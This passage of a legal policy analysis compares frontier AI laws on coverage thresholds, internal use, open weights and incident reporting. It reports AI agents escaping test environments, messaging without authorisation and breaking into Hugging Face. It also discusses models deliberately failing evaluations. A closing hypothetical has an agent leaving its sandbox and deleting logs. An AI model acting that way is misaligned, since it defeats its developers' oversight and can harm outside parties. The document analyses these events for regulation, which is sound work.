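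The July text also has a smaller gap. Read literally, its definition of an affiliate covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a subsidiary that its parent owns directly might not count. This looks like a drafting error, which Trahan could correct in the version she is now writing.

Any spending test needs accounting rules, and developers can exploit loose ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules count only the main training run and omit repeated work and abandoned branches, developers can hide substantial parts of their work. The paper recommends counting the cost of preparing data and of any teacher models used for distillation, but excluding openly available resources. The exclusion is fair to small developers who build on free software, but if open-weight models count as open resources, a company could start from a model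 that cost someone else $500 million and report only its own additional spending.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

All these rules use money to sort developers that a compute threshold has already selected. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose selecting developers by their spending instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could count only spending on compute.

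Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that compute is a weak measure. In the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect more surprises of this kind. They argue that the list of frontier companies and the amounts they spend will change much more slowly than the models, and that legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily.

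They also argue that some of the danger doesn't come from any particular model. A developer might fail to guard an algorithmic secret that a foreign government could use to build its own powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological threats and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A regulator who examined each model separately could miss what the agent might do with the other model's knowledge.

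They compare AI systems with drugs and bank products. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill generally does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. A federal charter for AI companies would take company-level supervision further.

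These arguments support duties for the whole company more strongly than they support a spending test. A law that covers a developer because of one large model can also require that developer to protect its secrets and screen its staff. The state laws already require large developers to describe their internal governance and how they decide on internal use. A spending test adds coverage of companies whose models all stay below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention systems in which hundreds of small models work in parallel, and ask why these should be less dangerous than one large model.

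Spending tests also depend on technical definitions. The sample clause counts only spending on research into models for a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Without some such limit, the clause would cover a car company that spends $2 billion on self-driving software, but the limit lets lawyers argue over which projects are meant to produce such models. The FRONTIER Act avoids this argument by counting all AI development, and relies on its compute threshold to exclude the car company.

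### Small companies with capable models

Company tests could miss a dangerous model built by a small or very new company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has published a scenario in which "Unicorn AI", a spin-out from Google DeepMind, has just closed a large funding round and plans to spend much of the money on a training run that will take it to the frontier.

Suppose Unicorn raised $3 billion in March, has no revenue, and will spend $1.2 billion by December. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover it from the start of that plan, because planned spending counts. Anthropic's test would cover it because of the year's spending, if its model is large enough, but Baker Botts' summary doesn't make clear whether coverage would begin during the year or after it. California would put it in the lower tier, and the Great American AI Act draft would exempt it. A revenue test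 is therefore the worst at covering new companies, while a spending test can cover them if it counts planned spending.

Any company test with a threshold high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would miss a developer that never needs much money, even if the test is forward-looking. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every nine months, as the estimates for training compute suggest it might, a capability that first requires a $500 million training run would cost about $31 million to reach three years later. Fine-tuning a suitable open-weight model could cost even less.

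As with capable models below the compute threshold, this gap matters less for a law meant to reveal new risks than for one meant to prevent a known danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want the government to learn about new risks early, and for that purpose it is reasonable to watch the companies most likely to encounter them first. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

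### Four developers

The differences are easier to see with four invented developers, all of which offer their models in both Europe and the United States:

- A large laboratory has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $15 billion on AI research.
- A start-up has trained a model with just over 10^26 operations. It earns $60 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI research in each of the last three years.
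- A rich electronics company has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Its revenue is $40 billion, of which $800 million comes from AI, and it spends $2 billion a year on AI research.
- A private university has trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations. It takes in $3 billion a year from tuition, grants and its hospital.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework |
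|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| Start-up | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Not covered |
| Electronics company | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Passes the money test; coverage depends on what counts as a "very large" model |
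| University | Lighter duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up's position is the least stable. If its revenue fell to $45 million, the Great American AI Act draft would no longer apply to it, although its model would be the same. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a large frontier developer, because its three-year spending comes to $1.2 billion.

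The university falls outside the American laws only because its training run is small. Its income is six times California's $500 million threshold, and tuition and hospital fees would presumably count as gross revenue. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it could fall into the same tier as the large laboratory.

California's law and the Great American draft both exclude the electronics company despite its size, whether its model is mediocre or among the best in the world at finding software vulnerabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover the company if at least half of its AI research is on general-purpose models.

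### Definitions based on capability

Under Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado cites this as a definition that keeps up with technology, since the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. Taken literally, the definition is very narrow, because it excludes even a close second. The presumption at 10^25 operations covers many more models. A relative standard can also stop covering last year's best model even though that model has not become any safer.

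The Commission uses seven criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it indicates how many people a fault would affect. The university's model in the table could therefore come under the stricter rules if it proved unexpectedly capable or became very popular.

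The main definition in President Biden's revoked executive order covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 10^26 threshold was only a placeholder for this definition. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Unlike the European standard, the definition would not have excluded a dangerous model just because better models had appeared.

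SB 1047 briefly had a capability test as well. The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced the capability test with the $100 million cost condition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the capability test would have extended coverage to efficient models below the compute threshold, whereas the cost condition exempted cheap models above it.

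The same analysis describes a test based on how well regulators understand a model rather than how capable it is. American law on toxic chemicals treats a substance as new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps, and new substances need a license. A law on AI could similarly cover models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand, and stop covering them once they do. This approach suits the worry that models may have unpredictable abilities, but someone would have to decide when a model is familiar enough, and a familiar model may still be dangerous.

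### Who keeps the definition up to date

Maldonado would leave the definition to CAISI, in consultation with the private sector. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI's director would only recommend, each year from 2028, whether to update the key definitions. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It would also require this official to choose thresholds that include every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk. If a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, the official would be required to include its developer but unable to lower the thresholds to do so.

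Letting an agency write the definition has become legally riskier since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024. Before then, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, and a court upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. A court today would decide for itself which reading was better. Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly authorizing an agency to define "frontier model", but an agency authorized only to update a compute threshold might not be able to replace it with a test of capability. Making a new rule also usually takes from several months to several years, and developers may replace their best models several times in that period.

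### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, proposes several levels of danger instead of a single threshold. The standards agency NIST would set the levels with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would require certain safeguards, much as the government requires stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test the levels against real incidents.

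One advantage of levels over a yes-or-no test is that a model slightly better at cyberattacks than its predecessor could move up one level and face somewhat stricter security requirements. A single threshold would put it under all of the rules or none. But the proposal still needs a test for coverage, because it would place federal examiners inside companies "developing the most advanced AI models" and doesn't say how to determine which companies those are.

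It also allows only six months to publish the levels and a plan for using them. Scientists can classify a virus because they know how it spreads and how often it kills, but comparable measurements for AI are mostly missing. In a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists evaluation methods, and metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, among the things that do not yet exist, and estimates that the work will take several years. Six months seems far too short to develop a scale for loss of control, though it might be enough for a rough cyber scale, because agencies can observe whether a model breaks into a test network.

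Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025 and may chair it again in January, also wants NIST to write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Her October outline includes agents that escape secure testing environments among the risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Somebody would have to establish that a system is capable of catastrophic harm before the standards could apply to it.

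### Measuring capability

Developers can best measure what their models can do because they have the models, the computers and most of the specialists. They also have the most to lose from a bad result. If a law applied only to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities, a company could avoid the law by not testing for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives perverse, because the public relies on these same companies for much of what it knows about the risks. A law can reduce the problem by requiring tests from every developer above some compute or spending threshold, and using the results only to decide how strict the further duties are.

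Government testing has a different weakness if the standard is secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished its framework for these reviews by early August but was still keeping it confidential in September. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests publishing the compute or capability level that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified. Developers could then tell whether they were subject to review without learning how to pass it. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with published limits on encryption key length, for example.

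Defenders of compute thresholds point out that a test of the finished model comes too late for duties that apply during training. SB 1047's phrase "could reasonably be expected" avoided this problem by allowing a forecast in place of a measurement. In practice, the developer would base such a forecast mostly on the results of earlier models and on compute, the measure that the capability test was meant to improve on.

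Test scores also stop being informative as models improve. If two models answer 196 and 198 of 200 benchmark questions correctly (98 and 99 percent), the results do not show which is better, because chance alone produces a typical error of about one percentage point in the first score. A relative standard such as the EU's then depends on newer and harder tests, and a developer can't know in advance which ones the regulator will use. A fixed score avoids that uncertainty, but many models may reach it after a few years.

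A model can also do worse in a test than in use, sometimes because the testers did not try hard enough. If a model finds a way into a protected computer in 20 percent of attempts, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but an attacker can make thousands of attempts. A developer that wants a low score can allow few attempts, withhold useful tools or test a version that refuses dangerous requests.

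A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, though they note that researchers disagree about how far this predicts behavior outside the laboratory. A model that deliberately failed a test would score the same as one that lacked the ability, so a high score is much better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Regulators can reasonably use a high score to bring a model under stricter rules, but before exempting a model because of a low score, they need to know how hard the testers tried to get a higher one.

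## Which stages of a model's life are covered

A model comes into existence gradually, which makes it hard to choose the stage at which a rule should apply. Its developer trains it for weeks or months and saves working copies during that time. Staff test these copies, often before training ends, and may start using one to write the company's software. After release, customers can usually send requests to the model while its parameters stay on the developer's computers, though some developers also publish the parameters. The developer keeps changing the model after release.

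Product law traditionally focuses on release, because the public has little contact with a car or a drug before it is sold. But an AI model connected to tools can affect outsiders before it is released. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face attack

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorized internet access to 26 May. The agents used a shared internal software service for both. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the service in early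 July did not grasp its significance. They had the service repaired, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The tests measured how well the models could exploit flaws in software. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents working on those 198 began searching for answers on other companies' systems. By 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

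A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never released it. The safeguards were also weaker than those on OpenAI's public products, which is common in tests of this kind because a developer learns little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to. The developer therefore learns most about a model's dangerous abilities while it has fewer safeguards than it will ever have when customers use it.

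A rule that applied only from testing onward would still have missed the early warning signs of the breach, which appeared during training. OpenAI missed several of these signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders know about the training period mainly from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence for regulating training is therefore less independent than the evidence for regulating testing.

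### Internal models under the EU AI Act

Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the EU AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. An accident in a test environment could therefore fall outside the Act.

The Act's text mostly supports him. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Act separately excludes models that serve only scientific research, but a commercial laboratory hardly needs that exclusion as long as it keeps a model off the market.

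However, the exclusion has limits. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris could not rely on this exemption, because the screening affects the applicants' rights. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that writes the code for its successor. The successor will be a product, so the first model's work could count as essential to a product, but it could also count as just part of research.

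The Act also covers development when a developer plans to sell the model. For example, the duty to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold can arise during training. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes whatever the same company does to it afterwards. That month the Commission also published a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter, including OpenAI, agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at set points during development.

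Huijts is therefore right about models that their developers never intend to sell, such as the main model in the July attack, but only partly right about the attack as a whole. OpenAI reports that agents running on another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the break-ins and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the exclusion for work before marketing would no longer have covered its tests of that model. The Act's duties on security and serious incidents could then apply to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model, which played the larger part in the attack.

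The Act's research exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An escape from a closed test doesn't fit that definition, even if one could argue that the agents took the test into the real world. Huijts also considers the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce certain systemic risks. That law is also of little help when the model is an internal system and not part of the regulated service.

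Because many European duties depend on a model being placed on the market, a developer can postpone them by holding the model back. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. Delay protects European customers from a flawed product, but it would not have protected Hugging Face.

### Internal use in California and the federal drafts

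California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company's use of its own model does not count, but large frontier developers still have duties covering internal use. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of these risks, unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

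The Great American AI Act draft has similar provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the draft's separate reporting channel for risks from internal use as an addition to the state laws, but California's quarterly summaries already cover those risks.

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models. The July attack is good evidence for this view. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because customers, journalists and academics can expose a flaw in a public model, while employees may be the only people able to see a flaw in an internal one.

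The main objection is that a large laboratory runs thousands of experiments, most of them harmless, and a filing for each would delay research while giving the government little information. California avoids this by asking for periodic summaries. But a company can report only what it has understood. If OpenAI had filed a summary at the end of June, it might well have omitted the agents' messages, because the people responsible for security did not yet see why the messages mattered.

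The FRONTIER Act, whose July text is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. Large developers would file internal-use summaries every three months, as in California, but could follow another schedule only if the government agreed. They would also have to register before they could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. Registration is therefore one of the few duties in these texts that apply to training itself. For very large developers, a licensed independent verification organization would assess the risks of internal use. An assessor with access to staff and records could have found the team that noticed the agents' messages in May, but one who reported twice a year might have found it too late.

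Whether the July attack counts as an incident depends on how the law defines one. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that went around the controls had deceived anyone. The FRONTIER Act keeps the deception provision and drops the injury requirement for loss of control, so the attack would probably qualify if the model was above the compute threshold. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for its training compute. An incident report would also have to state whether the incident involved internal use.

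### Testing before release

Most legislators want developers to test frontier models before release. The EU requires evaluations of models with systemic risk, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. California requires a large developer's release report to summarize the risk assessments it made under its own framework, but does not prescribe a particular test.

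The Great American AI Act draft would add a voluntary federal testing program for foundation models, AI virtual agents and robots that contain foundation models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, part of his July package, would instead make secure testing mandatory before deployment, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Secure testing is important because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities without setting containment standards could lead to more of the kind of testing that went wrong in July. OpenAI has voluntarily promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring.

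Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute is respected for its testing, but companies cooperate voluntarily and can refuse access to a new model. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British policy. It treats weak controls on training, containment and internal use as one gap and the lack of safety evidence before release as another. The distinction is useful because a company could pass every test required for release and still run those tests in an environment that agents can escape.

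Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to a third party primarily for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so outside testers can have the access they need before release. Without that exception, a developer would have to publish its report before asking anyone outside to examine the model. A company that described a trial with 50,000 users as an evaluation would have to show that evaluation was the trial's primary purpose.

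The table shows what three of the texts require at each stage, with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer notifies the Commission once it knows a model for the market will pass 10^25 operations | Company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training; large ones need a framework | Large developers must register |
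| Testing | Evaluations for models with systemic risk that are going to market | Large developers describe their testing in their frameworks | As in California; outside assessment of very large developers |
| Internal use | Mostly excluded | Large developers manage the risks and send summaries | As in California; outside assessment of very large developers |
| Release | All duties apply | Public report by release day | Public report by release day |
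| Later modification | Duties continue; another company may take them on | New report if the change is substantial | New report if the change is substantial |
| Publication of weights | No open-source exemption for models with systemic risk | No separate rule | Counts as a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment |

### When a modified model counts as new

Because developers change their models all the time, American texts require a new report only for a substantial change. SB 53 does not define what counts as substantial. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, a new feature and the release of a model weight.

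This definition depends on what people can do with the model. If a developer gives an unchanged model a tool for running code on customers' servers, it may have to report again. That makes sense, because tools can add to the danger as much as training does. But suppose the developer retrains the model and makes it much better at cyberattacks. Read literally, the definition might not cover this if the developer still offers the model to the same customers in the same way. The developer would then have to report only if the result counted as a "new" model, and the bill does not define "new".

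The same phrase appears in the bill's formula for training compute, which counts operations spent on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". A change in how a company deploys a model uses almost no training compute, so the phrase must mean something else in the formula. Congress could fix this by using a separate term for each meaning.

The definition is also somewhat circular, because a change is substantial only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, and somebody has to decide whether an assessment is necessary before doing one. Developers would explain in their frameworks how they decide this. The bill gives the government 180 days after enactment to write criteria, one of three sets of rules due by then, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

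The EU's numerical rule applies to companies that modify another company's model. The forum post *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* describes how the AI Office, before writing its guidelines, asked the public when companies that fine-tune models should become legally responsible for them. Under the rule the Commission chose, a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original carried systemic risk, the company takes on the duties for that category.

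Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier estimate would take about 37 days to perform that many operations, at a cost of roughly $16 million at $1.80 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about one five-thousandth of that third. If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

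The high figure spares universities and start-ups that specialize a model for uses such as medical records, and they can calculate before they start whether they will exceed it. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A small amount of fine-tuning, far below the one-third threshold, can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking. A test based on the change in dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but it would require every small company that fine-tunes a model to do the kind of evaluation that large laboratories find difficult.

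The American texts leave the position of these companies unclear. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations stays above the 10^26 threshold, however small the change. But the bill does not specify whether the company that fine-tuned it has "trained" a frontier model. Even if it has, the money thresholds would exempt a small company from the heavier duties, though it would still have to file a report at release.

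### Models with published weights

If a model on a developer's own servers proves dangerous, the developer can add a filter, close a customer's account or switch the model off. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's knowledge, and later corrections reach only those who choose to install them. A duty on the developer can therefore prevent a model from spreading only if it applies at or before publication.

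In January 2025, Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of launch, but people could still download the model's weights, including from Hugging Face, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor, said at a panel in September that no one knew how to deal with distributed open-weight models, as Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports.

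The EU exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the usual technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if a model carries systemic risk. CEPS considers this arrangement sensible, although enforcing it depends on whether European authorities can reach the developer.

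The compute threshold may also miss capable models. According to DeepSeek, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A model like V3 would therefore keep its open-source relief unless the Commission designated it individually. A Commission spokesperson told the legal news service Out-Law in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

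The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already sells, if doing so calls for a new risk assessment. The report would inform outsiders, but by itself it would not stop the developer from publishing the weights. To make the report useful, the developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them soon after publication. The July text does not require this test, though the government could ask for it in its rules on safety frameworks.

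People who favor open models worry that rules designed for irreversible release would amount to a ban. Researchers use published weights to study how models work and to repeat one another's experiments, which they can't fully do through a company's paid service. Small businesses use open models to avoid depending on a few suppliers. Strict rules would also favor companies that sell access to closed models, some of which are helping to shape the rules. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology paper that warns of regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", rules whose costs keep new competitors out.

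These are good reasons to cover only a small class of models, but they are less persuasive for exempting open models that are among the most capable in the world. Most academic work doesn't need the weights of a new frontier model on the day it appears. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Researchers would lose some time, but the developer could still withdraw the model while its worst faults were being discovered.

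The benefit of a delay depends on what other developers publish. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and the British committee notes that Chinese companies are publishing more and more open-weight models. A six-month delay would still give software companies time to fix flaws, but it would help less against biological weapons.

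## Duties to disclose, report incidents and be audited

The American frontier laws mostly require companies to document how they handle dangerous models and show those documents to the public, a state office or an auditor. California's SB 53 came first, and the other American texts borrow most of its wording. The large laboratory from the earlier comparison, which earns $20 billion a year from AI, has the full set of duties.

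### The framework and the release report

The laboratory first has to write a frontier AI framework, publish it and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists ten subjects the framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors.

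Each company describes its own approach to each subject. One company might write that it tests whether a model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, and that it restricts access if the model scores above 40 percent. A competitor could set the threshold at 80 percent and also comply, because the statute contains no minimum.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years.

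The second document is a report that the developer publishes by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. For small frontier developers, the report lists the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that leading laboratories already publish with most models.

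The extra work for these companies is therefore modest. The larger change is that a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk now breaks the law, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

New York, Illinois and the Great American AI Act draft call for nearly the same two documents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the two states also require large developers to keep current filings on their ownership. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The EU's approach may therefore give officials more information than California's does, but the public less.

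### What counts as a catastrophe

In California, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
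- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Losses in share value don't count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in a similar form. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice to a million people and 60 of them died, that would probably not qualify either, because the chatbot did none of the three things and the deaths happened separately.

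The Great American AI Act draft drops the words "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This could matter for slow, repetitive crimes. Suppose an agent steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 bank accounts over several months, or $1.2 billion in total. A lawyer in California could argue that these were 600,000 incidents, each far below the threshold, but that argument would not help under the draft.

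The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader than California's and sets no casualty threshold. The Code requires companies to examine four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's definition has no equivalent of harmful manipulation.

### Which incidents a developer must report

California recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such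 behavior.

A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a frontier model, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was injured, which might be a year later. The federal draft closes this gap because its definition of an incident does not require actual harm. But that definition leaves out deception, so it is broader than the state definitions in one respect and narrower in another.

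A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The federal draft sets the same two deadlines, with reports going to CAISI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

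New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report an incident. In New York, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to a restatement of the statute by IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk management guidance. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies there.

The second starting point matters for large companies, where one team can know something that managers don't. At OpenAI, for example, a team noticed unauthorized activity by agents weeks before managers understood what it meant. A court would have to decide whether a company "learns" a fact when an engineer sees it or when somebody senior understands it.

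The main drawback of a three-day deadline for developers is that they may know little by then and have to file an incomplete report, though both California and New York let them amend it later. The shorter deadline gives the state up to 12 more days to warn other developers or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

The public sees little of these reports. Both states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only yearly summaries of anonymized, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Because so few companies build frontier models, the states may have to remove most of the useful details to keep readers from guessing which company had an incident.

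### An escape that harms nobody

Suppose the large laboratory is testing how well an agent repairs software, in an environment without internet access. On the night of 1 March 2027, the agent finds that a server for software updates has an open connection to the internet. It uses this connection to read the solution to its task on a public forum, then finishes the task. It takes no private data and damages nothing. An engineer sees all this in the logs on the morning of 2 March.

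The laboratory has nothing to report in California because nobody stole the weights, nobody was hurt, and the agent hid nothing. The result should be the same in New York and Illinois, since their definitions closely follow California's. Under the federal draft, the laboratory would probably have to report to CAISI by 17 March if the agent leaving the test environment counts as a loss of control.

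Suppose the agent also deleted the log entries that recorded its visit to the public forum, and the engineer found them in a backup. California's deception clause could then apply, because the test was about repairing software and nobody had designed it to provoke deception. The laboratory could still argue that visiting a public forum does not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could answer that an agent able to leave a closed environment and hide the evidence could do the same for a more harmful purpose. The state has the better argument, but the wording supports either reading. If the state is right, the report is due by 17 March in California and by 5 March in New York.

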